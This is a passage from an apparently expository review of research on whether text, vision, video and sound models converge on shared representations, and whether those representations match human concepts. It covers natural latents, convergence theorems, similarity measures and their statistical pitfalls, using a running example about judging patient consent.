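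Huh and colleagues recognise this limit. They doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a reviewer asked them how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the information two models' inputs share limits how closely the models can agree. In support, they found that language models agreed better with vision models when captions were more detailed. On this account, video improves a text model's concepts where writers leave things out. If the text already contains enough information, Huh and colleagues expect training on paired images and text mainly to reduce the number of examples the model needs.

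Even with perfect information, the exact similarities depend on the training objective. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves, for another simplified world, that learners with different contrastive objectives produce the same order of distances but not the same geometry. Two models could both place a long pause closer to a talkative relative than a quick signature is, but differ in how much closer.

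### Concepts that the world favours

John Wentworth reached a similar prediction from a different starting point. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* claims that, for most systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system, and that these summaries are the concepts people typically use. It also claims that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

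In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik, Leon and Lawrence explain the idea with the example of a mouse running from a cat. The cat's position and direction affect the mouse, and would affect most other creatures with most other goals. The mouse doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise soon hides such small effects. Similarly, any small patch of a turning gear reveals how fast the whole gear is turning, but the velocity of a single atom can't be detected from the far side.

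Different minds could still know different parts of the same set of concepts. Somebody who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will learn it from a few examples. The hypothesis predicts that a general AI system could learn any human concept in the same way, and that we could learn most of its concepts, apart from those too complex for our brains. The hypothesis also covers things people have made, and Erik and colleagues think the concept of a car is probably as natural as that of a tree.

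The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Image networks often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But an early study of whether networks converge found features that appeared in only some of them. A later study trained small networks on an algebra task and found that they learned different representations, even with the same design and the same data in the same order.

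### A guarantee of translation

Two models can make identical predictions while using completely different internal variables, a point Wentworth and Lorell (2025) trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In *Natural Latents*, they look for conditions that guarantee one agent's concept can be translated into another's.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that both agents can observe, and let Λ be a latent variable, which an agent has to infer. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

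- Mediation: once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

One example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated regions of the gas. You can measure the temperature in either region, so it satisfies redundancy. It also satisfies mediation, because once you know it, you can learn practically nothing about the motions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

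Suppose Alice has a natural latent Λ, and Bob makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but has his own latent, which satisfies mediation. The theorem implies that Bob's latent must determine Λ. X₁ and X₂ each contain Λ, so Λ is part of the information they share. Bob's latent accounts for everything they share, so it must contain Λ too. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other.

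No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. X₁ itself satisfies mediation, since once you know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it, so Bob might use X₁ as his latent. Alice's latent would then have to be recoverable from X₁ alone. Bob might instead use X₂, so her latent must also be recoverable from X₂ alone. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The two batches usually agree, but they may not if the coin is almost fair, so redundancy holds only approximately. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often, compared with 1 bit if the bias revealed nothing about it.

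In AI safety, Alice is the human and Bob is the machine. Whether the translation is certain to exist then depends mostly on whether our concept is a natural latent, since the machine's latent only has to satisfy mediation. But the theorem applies only to observations about which both make the same predictions. A model that has read only the consent notes makes no predictions about pauses, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether it has our concept of reluctance. Training on recordings could remove that obstacle, but somebody would still have to find the translation, and the theorem doesn't provide a method for doing so.

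### Testing "chair" and "consent"

*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes the literature on natural latents for working through too few examples, and too loosely. Whether a given concept is a natural latent depends heavily on which observed variables one chooses as X₁ and X₂.

Suppose first that the two parts are the legs and the seat of one object, and Λ is whether the object is a chair. Redundancy fails because you can't tell from the legs alone whether the object is a chair or, say, a table. Mediation also fails because, even if you know the object is a chair, finding that its legs are oak makes an oak seat much more likely.

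The result is better if X₁ is a random batch of 500 chairs, X₂ is another such batch, and Λ is the general facts about chairs. An earlier essay, also called *Natural Latents*, treats dogs in roughly this way, with the general properties of dogs as a latent between individual dogs. You can learn from either batch that seats are usually about knee height and can bear a person's weight. Once you know all such facts, you can learn little more about the second batch from the first. "Chair" therefore nearly passes, although someone had to separate the chairs from the stools beforehand. A learner without labels would have to find the group and its general properties together, as clustering programs do.

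This version of the test works with either text or images. Photographs show the height of a seat, and furniture catalogues list it. A text model and a vision model could both learn most facts about chairs, though a catalogue probably contains little about how people lean back in them.

In a single case, "consent" can fail both redundancy and mediation. Suppose X₁ is the doctor's question and X₂ is the patient's response, and she nods. The nod means yes if the doctor asked "Shall we go ahead?" and no if the doctor asked "Would you rather wait?" Redundancy fails because neither the question nor the nod alone reveals whether she consented. It also fails if X₁ is the whole conversation and X₂ is what she says about the operation a month later, because she may regret an operation she freely agreed to if it went badly, or be glad she gave in to her family if it went well. Mediation fails in this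 second example too, because her fear of anaesthetics could show up on both occasions whether or not she consented.

Batches help again, but only if the judgements in them follow a shared standard. Suppose nurses have judged whether each patient consented in two batches of 500 recorded consultations. If all the nurses apply the same standard, a careful reader could learn it from either batch, and after reading the first could predict the judgements in the second about as well as anyone. The nurses' standard would then be close to a natural latent.

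Without the judgements, the recordings still show who paused, who signed and whose son answered for her, but not how much pressure makes an agreement invalid. A model could learn everything about how patients behave and still not learn where people draw that line. Even with the judgements included, redundancy would fail if the two batches came from hospitals with different standards, because neither batch would show the other hospital's standards.

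### A theorem about separately trained models

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun present a result that helps clarify which training methods should make models agree. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn from "positive pairs" of inputs that developers treat as views of the same thing. Training brings the vectors of each pair together, while a second part of the objective stops the network from giving every input the same vector.

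The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that no two states look the same within any modality. It also assumes that positive pairs join the same states with the same probabilities in every modality, and that the objective has a single best solution, apart from rotations of the whole space. Under these assumptions, networks that train separately on different modalities and reach their best solutions learn the same arrangement of the world's states, up to a rotation. This is because images and text are then just two ways of labelling the same states, so both networks are solving the same problem.

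Finding the rotation takes only as many matched examples as the representation has dimensions, provided the examples are varied enough. If the assumptions held for a model and a person, a few hundred examples could be enough to translate fully between their representations. But real modalities lose information, and Balestriero and LeCun say that none of their experiments meets the assumptions exactly. They also have not proved that the training objective they used has a unique best solution.

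According to the theorem, what a network learns depends mostly on the choice of training pairs. Two captions that different people wrote for one photograph share the scene but not the wording, so recording the wording doesn't help a network that learns from such pairs. Two fragments of one caption share the wording as well as the scene. Language models predict each word from the words before it in the same document, which Balestriero and LeCun argue resembles learning from fragments.

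One test of this idea used three text encoders of the same size and the same set of captions. It compared each encoder with a separately trained image encoder by the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the average share of an item's closest neighbours that two models have in common. The encoder that learned from different captions of the same picture scored .062, compared with .047 for the one that learned from fragments and .042 for the one trained on next-word prediction. The score expected by chance was .010.

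The text encoder that agreed best with vision has 109 million parameters and was trained on texts that accompany 940 million web images, but not on the images. On 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, its agreement score with DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, was .184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger, scored .154. Another 109-million-parameter encoder, trained to predict the next word in the same texts, scored .111, so the texts alone don't explain the result.

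The lead over Qwen is less secure than the comparison between methods. The .184 score is an average of three training runs. A fourth run, with a different setting, scored .121, and including it lowers the average to .168. Some visual information also probably reached the text encoder through the captions, because two of the three texts for each picture came from an image-captioning program that processes pictures with CLIP, which was trained on pictures and captions together. In a separate comparison, replacing the program's captions with a paraphrase made only from text reduced the score from .107 to .060.

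Developers also have to know which texts describe the same scene. This is easy for photographs, but for consent they would have to decide what counts as the same. If they paired two nurses' accounts of the same consultation, the model would learn what the accounts had in common. If only one nurse mentioned the patient's hesitation, training would tend to discard that detail, as it would a quirk of the nurse's writing. If developers instead paired different consultations in which a court had ruled the consent valid, the pairs would reflect the court's concept of consent. Agreement between two models trained on these pairs would then show that both had learned the concept from the court's rulings.

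### Shared statistics and human values

The mathematics behind both convergence results describes how often things occur together. *Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging but denies that this mathematics reveals a shared reality behind the data. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, it proposes that categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and that their members resemble one another as relatives do, without all sharing any one feature. On this reading, vision and language fit together because people use both in the same activities. Huh and colleagues allow for something similar in a footnote, where they say the pattern of co-occurrence might itself be the "platonic reality".

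*Reality and Practice* seems right about what the mathematics shows, and the gap has practical consequences. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this gap to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. It might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. The kind of statistics used to compare models can't determine which of these it represents. In the same way, two models could agree perfectly about the hospital's patients because both represent consent, or because both represent "consent or a convincing appearance of it", which is the concept a human simulator would need.

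Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, also accept the shared structure and reject the Platonic explanation. Their clearest example is dragons. The English word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", its Portuguese counterpart lies near "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters. Dragons don't exist, so real dragons can't explain this pattern. Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared structure to the people who produce the texts, pictures and recordings, which all reflect the world as humans experience it.

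Erik and colleagues extend the point to morality. On some philosophical theories, words such as "good" and "ought" don't describe the world. On many others they do, but goodness depends on more basic facts, so there is "no form of the good" for models to converge on. They suggest that if human values were natural abstractions that most AI systems learned, even crude alignment methods might work. If they weren't, models might still share many of our other concepts, which would make the models easier to interpret.

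Co-occurrence statistics can capture how people apply a value-laden word, but only if the data include people applying it. For example, two hospitals might each have 100 patients. In both, families pressure 20 of the patients, and all 100 sign a consent form. Both hospitals record "consented" for the 80 patients who weren't pressured. The first also records it for 4 of the 20 who were, and the second for all 20.

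| Records | PMI of family pressure and "consented" |
|---|---|
| First hospital | −1.44 |
| Second hospital | 0 |
| Both together | −0.43 |

Video of the patients could be identical in the two hospitals, so the difference comes entirely from what the staff write. A model trained on both sets of records without knowing which hospital each came from would learn a standard that neither hospital uses. If it did know, it could learn both standards, but it couldn't determine from the statistics which one to apply to a new patient.

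This is less of a problem if the aim is to match human concepts, which may well be products of human practice, than if the aim is to find moral truths. On the relational reading, we should expect a model that learns from what people say and do to acquire their concepts. But *Reality and Practice* adds that the practice keeps changing, while the models capture it at one moment. If the second hospital adopted the first one's standard tomorrow, models trained on its old records would still learn the abandoned standard.

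## How far models of text, images, video and sound agree

Real photographs and captions don't meet the conditions of Balestriero and LeCun's theorem, so researchers have to measure how far separately trained models agree. Several groups have done so since 2024, and their conclusions seem to contradict one another. Much of the conflict comes from how they measured agreement.

### Three measures of agreement

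Two models usually have different numbers of dimensions, so researchers can't compare their coordinates directly. Instead, they give both models the same items, for example a picture to one and its caption to the other, and compare how each model arranges the set.

Suppose one model takes the notes on five consultations as input and another takes the videos. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each model places the patients along a line.

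| Patient | Position in the text model | Position in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| Ann signs at once | 1 | 0 |
| Beth signs after a long pause | 0 | 3 |
| Carol signs after her son nods | 3 | 2 |
| Dora refuses | 20 | 20 |
| Eve refuses and walks out | 24 | 24 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of closest neighbours that two models have in common, and it depends on how many neighbours (k) one compares. With k = 1, Ann's nearest neighbour is Beth in the text model and Carol in the video model, so she scores 0. Beth and Carol also score 0, while Dora and Eve are each other's nearest neighbour in both models and score 1. The average is 0.4. For n items, two unrelated arrangements would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.25 here. With k = 2 the score rises to 0.8, because each signer's two closest neighbours are the other two signers in both models.

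Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes the distance between every pair of items in each model, ranks the distances from shortest to longest, and correlates the two models' rankings. Here there are ten pairs, and the correlation is 0.88.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each model's average position. It then makes a table for each model of the dot products between all pairs of items. If K and L are the two tables,

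CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. For positions on a line, this equals the square of the ordinary correlation between them, which is 0.98 here. The wide gap between patients who signed and patients who refused accounts for nearly all of that score. The two models disagree about which of the three signers are most alike, and CKA barely registers it.

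### The result that started the debate

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models from three families. For each picture and its caption, they counted how many of the 10 nearest neighbours were the same in both models. They didn't know which layers to compare, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

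Language and vision models agreed more when the language model was better at predicting text, and also when the vision model was better. CLIP, which was trained on captions, agreed most with the language models, but it agreed less after further training to classify photographs. Language models that agreed more with vision models also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

The highest score was about 0.16, so even the best pairs shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is about 16 times the score expected by chance, but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

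They also tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They set it aside as too strict for their purpose because it also counts the similarity a model assigns to unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### Why larger networks score higher

The trend could be an artefact if larger models score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two such reasons.

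A representation's width, or number of dimensions, can inflate CKA. With many dimensions and few items, some directions in one model will line up with directions in the other by chance, and CKA adds up these chance matches. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the average CKA after shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures as √(pq)/(n − 1), where p and q are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two models and n is the number of items. With 1,024 items and 100 effective dimensions in each model, unrelated representations would score about 0.10. With 400 in each, they would score about 0.39. The nearest-neighbour score hardly has this problem, because its chance level depends only on n and the number of neighbours compared, k.

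When agreement is measured by the best-matching pair of layers, deeper networks tend to score higher by chance because they have more pairs to search. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each picture with a random caption, repeat the whole search over layers, and record the best score. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that unrelated models would exceed only 5% of the time. A raw score s then becomes

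(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.45 against a threshold of 0.38. Their corrected scores are 0.14 and 0.11, so the larger model no longer agrees better.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability before and after the correction.

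| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after rotating one model onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After the correction, the models still shared neighbours, but most of the trend in global similarity disappeared. Even among close neighbours, the models did not agree on the distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which says that models converge on which items are near each other but not on how near they are.

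The correction shows whether two models agree more than they would by chance, but not whether 0.16 is high, because similarity between representations has no natural scale, as Gröger and colleagues acknowledge.

### What happens with more pictures

A set of 1,024 pictures may contain only a few vehicles, so two models can choose the same neighbours for a photograph of a car because the set has no better matches. With a million pictures, a vision model can sensibly choose a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model can just as sensibly choose a different picture whose caption is about the same make of car.

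*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. The researchers kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as starting points and used the models to find each item's neighbours in larger and larger collections, after removing near-duplicates. The table gives the scores for DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model with three billion parameters.

| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
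|---|---|---|
| Nearest one | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest ten | 0.135 | 0.008 |

In a collection of 15 million items, the models agree on average on less than 1% of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Most of the matches that Koepke and colleagues inspected in the larger collections were duplicates their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

Pairs of models that work with the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 for agreement on the larger collections. So models of the same modality find similar fine structure, but that structure differs between language models and vision models.

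The cross-modal score also held steady when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the items as the collection grew. The original test used ten neighbours, which was already about 1% of its set. Among 15 million items, 1% is 150,000 neighbours, which is closer to a broad category than to a group of similar cases. The same was true of the trend for stronger language models to agree better with vision models, which disappeared at a million items with ten neighbours but came back with 1% of the items.

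Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued since 2024, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 items. Among newer models, higher scores on tests of science questions, arithmetic, general knowledge and logic no longer came with closer agreement with vision models. The old trend line predicted their agreement less accurately than guessing the average. The trend partly continued on the original study's measures of text prediction and common sense. All these comparisons used versions of DINOv2 as the vision model, so any stall could partly reflect a limit of that model. The four sizes of DINOv2 gave the same result, but nobody has tested what happens when vision and language models both improve.

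The Wikipedia set has one caption per picture, although many captions can fit a picture and vice versa. Koepke and colleagues also tested sets with up to 11 captions for each picture, or 12 pictures for each caption, and the usual scores fell. With these additions, a picture's nearest neighbour may be another picture with the same caption, which has no separate counterpart among the texts. They therefore see the fall as a sign of a weakness in the nearest-neighbour test, not as evidence that the models differ.

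### Video and sound

There is less evidence about video and sound. Gröger and colleagues compared four sizes of a video model with the same families of language models. After correction, CKA showed no trend. The number of shared neighbours increased with the ability of the language model, but only for the two larger video models. The smaller ones seem to have been too weak for a better language model to increase it.

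Koepke and colleagues compared language models with a video model on 100,000 captioned videos and with a sound model on 100,000 captioned sound clips. Agreement fell as the collections grew when they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, but stayed stable when they compared its nearest 1% of items, as it did for pictures. Stronger language models agreed slightly better with the video model but no better with the sound model. Koepke and colleagues suspect the sound result is due to the clips' short captions, because a better language model can find little more in a caption that reads only "a man speaking".

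Neither study tested a recorded conversation in which tone of voice changes the meaning of the words, as in the consent video. A language model could already get the words from a transcript, so the interesting comparison would be of how models handle the pauses and the voice.

### Do longer captions close the gap?

If text and vision models disagree only because captions leave out detail, longer captions should make them agree more. Koepke and colleagues extended Huh and colleagues' test of caption detail to captions of up to 500 words. Another AI model wrote these captions for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into named categories.

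Agreement between vision and language models rose with the length of the text until somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then stopped rising. To judge the remaining gap, Koepke and colleagues used a same-modality ceiling, the agreement between two good vision models given the same photographs. Vision and language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling on CKA but only 51–58% on RSA.

Koepke and colleagues explain the difference by breaking each representation into patterns of variation, from the largest to the smallest. The three largest carry 80% of the weight in CKA. When the researchers kept only those three, RSA between vision and language was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the smaller patterns. The smaller patterns aren't noise, because restoring them kept raising each model's agreement with its own full representation.

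Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share coarse structure but differ in their fine structure. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it, such as a bat's world of echoes, and suggest that text and vision models have overlapping but distinct *Umwelten*.

One of their results doesn't fit this conclusion well. When they ranked only the distances between photographs in the same category, such as one breed of dog, agreement between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the ceiling, compared with 51–58% for all photographs together. So with rich captions, the models agree fairly well about which members of a category are alike, and differ most when all distances are ranked at once. The collapse in shared neighbours shows that the models rarely have the same few closest cases, but their distances within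 a category can still be similar.

### Attempts to reconcile the findings

Two papers from autumn 2026 tried to explain why these studies disagree. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because their local measure recorded only which items are neighbours, while their global measures also depended on distances. For a global measure that ignores distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length.

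For the five patients, the text model's tree links Beth to Ann, Ann to Carol, Carol to Dora and Dora to Eve. The video model's tree links Beth to Carol, Ann to Carol, Beth to Dora and Dora to Eve. The trees share two of their four links, so the overlap is 0.5.

In real vision and language models, this overlap stayed above chance after correction and generally grew with the models' ability. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally. They then gave less credit for a shared link when the two models disagreed about its length. Agreement fell, and its growth with model ability flattened as they made the penalty stricter. They found the same pattern with video and text.

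Their stricter settings, however, require very close agreement. If two models differ by 10% on the length of a link, the most tolerant setting gives 91% of the credit, and the middle setting gives less than 0.01%. Models that differ this much could still be close enough for many purposes.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that the studies reach different conclusions because some use stricter tests than others. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every neighbour. But models can agree on neighbours and still disagree on distances, so a pair can pass a weak test and fail a strict one. The paper reruns parts of each study with this in mind.

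It attributes the fall in shared neighbours at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest items in a large collection are closer than the ten nearest in a small one. On sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned pictures, the median score for vision and language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores became comparable across sizes when the neighbourhood covered the same share of each set. This explains why the score falls, but the vision and language models still don't agree on close cases. On the same sets, the score hardly fell for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting point.

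The paper also finds that most of the spanning-tree result repeats the nearest-neighbour result. A spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the two models shared. The remaining links, which carry the global information, matched more often than chance but showed no established trend with model size. The claim of global convergence by You and colleagues therefore has less independent support than it first appears.

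Correcting for chance can reverse a trend if the threshold rises faster than the score, as in the example of the small and large models above. The table shows the correlation between CKA and the size of the language model in four families, using the best pair of layers.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
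| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rows include only three model sizes each. When the researchers instead fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend went in the same direction as before in all four families. Global convergence therefore remains an open question.

Even shared neighbours depend on whether extreme values are trimmed from the representations before they are compared, as Huh and colleagues did. For the BLOOMZ family at middle layers, the trend in shared neighbours was 0.84 with trimming and −0.92 without it. Claims about whether agreement grows with size therefore deserve less confidence than measurements of how much agreement there is.

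Vision and language models arrange the items differently, and one model's distances are not just a stretched version of the other's. If they were, a single curve would convert one set of distances into the other. *From Plato to Aristotle* fitted such curves to 136 pairs of vision and language models. Beyond what a straight line explained, the best curve typically accounted for about a tenth of one per cent of the discrepancy or less.

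### Untrained models agree too

A high score might also come from the design of the networks, without any learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions whose parameters were random.

| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
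| Shared neighbours (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design, and that training makes them less alike. Comparing the models with a shuffled baseline wouldn't correct for the effect of shared design. Even an untrained network turns similar inputs into somewhat similar states, and shuffling destroys that match along with any match that came from learning.

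The gap may be smaller than the table suggests. On subsets of the same problems, Usama and Chang report an average CKA of 0.83 or more for trained models, so the result probably depends on which layers and problems are averaged. They also studied only text, where even untrained models receive the same words. An untrained vision model receives pixels, which don't resemble the words an untrained language model receives. The baseline therefore casts more doubt on comparisons within one modality, including the same-modality ceilings, than on comparisons between text and images.

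They also found that agreement depends on the stage of processing. They divided each network at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Models that encode a question similarly can apparently process it differently afterwards. The later layers may matter more for an assistant that has to act on a judgement about consent.

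### Translating between models without matched examples

Translating one model's representations into another's is a more practical test of agreement. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this between text encoders without matched examples. They gave their program one encoder's representations of a million passages and another encoder's representations of a million different passages.

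The program learns to convert each encoder's vectors into a common space and from there into the other encoder's space. It has to satisfy several requirements at once:

- The translated vectors must look like real vectors of the target encoder, so that a second network trained to spot fakes can't tell them apart.
- A vector translated there and back must return to where it started.
- Passages that were close to each other before translation must stay close afterwards.

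Jha and colleagues tested each translated vector by finding the nearest real vector among 8,192 passages in the target encoder and checking whether it belonged to the same passage. On text like the training data, which was from Wikipedia and questions typed into a search engine, it did between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of encoders. A standard matching method got almost none right for most pairs, even though it had the easier task of pairing up two lists of the same passages. For a few pairs of closely related encoders, the vectors were so alike that they hardly needed translating. The results are strong evidence that text encoders share a detailed structure. They are also worrying, because someone who steals a database of vectors could recover information about the documents behind them.

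The results for hospital records were much weaker. The table shows three translations by programs trained only on the Wikipedia material. Cosine similarity measures how closely a translated vector points in the right direction, with 1 as the maximum.

| Encoders | Correct passage, tweets | Correct passage, hospital records | Cosine similarity, tweets | Cosine similarity, hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
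| Granite to GTE | 95% | 8% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GTR to Granite | 98% | 51% | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GTR to E5 | 53% | 1% | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The translations of hospital records are about as close to their targets as the translations of tweets, but they often fail to identify the right record. This is probably because hospital records resemble one another much more than tweets do, so an error that hardly matters among tweets can leave hundreds of other records closer to the translation than the right one. In translations from Granite to GTE, the right record ranked 346th on average out of 8,192.

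Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same objective and modality, so their results don't show that the method would work between text and images. Using it to find a human concept inside a model would be even harder, because it needs a large collection of vectors from both the model and the person, and nobody has one for a person.

### Coarse agreement and disputed cases

Coarse agreement between models may be enough for a concept like "chair". Most chairs are easy to tell from other things, and it matters little whether two models agree about a bar stool. Agreement on borderline cases matters more for consent, because people rarely need help with the clear ones. For example, a hospital wants its assistant to notice when a patient has signed a consent form but may not have meant to agree, and such cases are usually borderline.

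Suppose a group of hospitals has 15 million recorded consultations, and relatives put pressure on the patient in 75,000 of them (0.5%). If two models agree only on neighbourhoods of 1% of the data, each neighbourhood contains 150,000 consultations. One neighbourhood could contain every pressured patient and just as many willing ones. The first model might separate the two groups within it while the second mixes them together, and the models' agreement score would be the same.

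Text models share fine structure with other text models, and vision models with other vision models, which suggests that modality affects how a model arranges similar cases. Training on video could therefore change which patients a model treats as alike. But none of these measures test whether the change would be an improvement. If the text and video models disagree about Beth, either could be closer to a nurse's view, or neither. They could also agree perfectly and both place Beth with Ann, as a willing patient, when most nurses would have stopped and asked Beth again.

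## Whether images and sound bring models closer to people

Researchers have to compare models with people to find out whether grounding makes the models more human-like. Objects and sensory qualities are a good place to start, because if seeing and hearing help with any concepts, they should help with the look of a flower or the pitch of a note. According to Pavlick, if grounded and text-only models represent a concept in measurably the same way, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to it, but if they differ, new data from people should eventually show which is the better model of the human mind.

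### Rating words by sense and body part

Psychologists have asked people how strongly they experience thousands of English words through each sense, or by moving each part of the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, put the same questions to four models for 4,442 words, such as "flower" and "justice". GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The ratings covered six sensory features (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body), five motor features, such as using the hand or the torso, and seven features not tied to a particular sense or body part, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Because the models kept generating disclaimers about having no body, the researchers asked how human beings experience the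 words.

Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people, using the agreement between one person and another as the benchmark. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model fell short of that benchmark.

| Features | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
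| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

RSA, which takes all the features of one kind together, also showed the models furthest from people on sensory and motor features. For the two GPT models, agreement was only slightly lower on sensory features than on the first group, but much lower on motor features. For the two Google models, agreement was already much lower on sensory features, and it was no lower on motor features than on sensory ones.

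This benchmark is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose each person's rating is a shared opinion plus personal noise, and the two have equal variance. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.5, but a model that always gave the shared opinion would correlate with each of them at about 0.71. A model can therefore match or beat the benchmark while missing part of what people agree on.

Rating words in isolation also complicates the results. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, point out that "table" can mean a piece of furniture or a grid of data, and that people who see the word alone probably rate its dominant meaning. If a model's rating reflects the other meaning, the mismatch looks like missing sensory knowledge. They collected new ratings of 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, and GPT-4's ratings of the words in context agreed reasonably well with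 people's. People also agreed less about actions than about senses. One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at about 0.64 for senses and 0.47 for actions. Disagreement among people could therefore explain part of the models' low motor scores, but not all of it, because the counts in the table already account for how much people agree.

### What the models with visual training gained

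If images made GPT-4 and Gemini more human-like, the gains should be largest on features that people associate with sight. Xu and colleagues measured this association using human ratings. Ratings of how easily people can imagine a thing correlate strongly with ratings of how much they experience it by sight (0.69), while taste ratings are almost uncorrelated with sight (0.01). A feature's correlation with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation between features in GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's gain over PaLM. Touch ratings also became more human-like, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a sign that knowledge from one sense can spread to another.

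The pattern is consistent with images helping, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in much more than images, and visual training can't easily explain its improvement on taste. Xu and colleagues report how far each model fell below the agreement between people, in standard deviations. On taste, GPT-3.5 fell short by 2.79 and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Photographs don't record flavour, so GPT-4 probably got most of this improvement from more text, greater size or better training. On sight, the shortfall shrank only from 2.10 for PaLM to 1.79 for Gemini. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later language model that takes no images, performed about as well as GPT-4.

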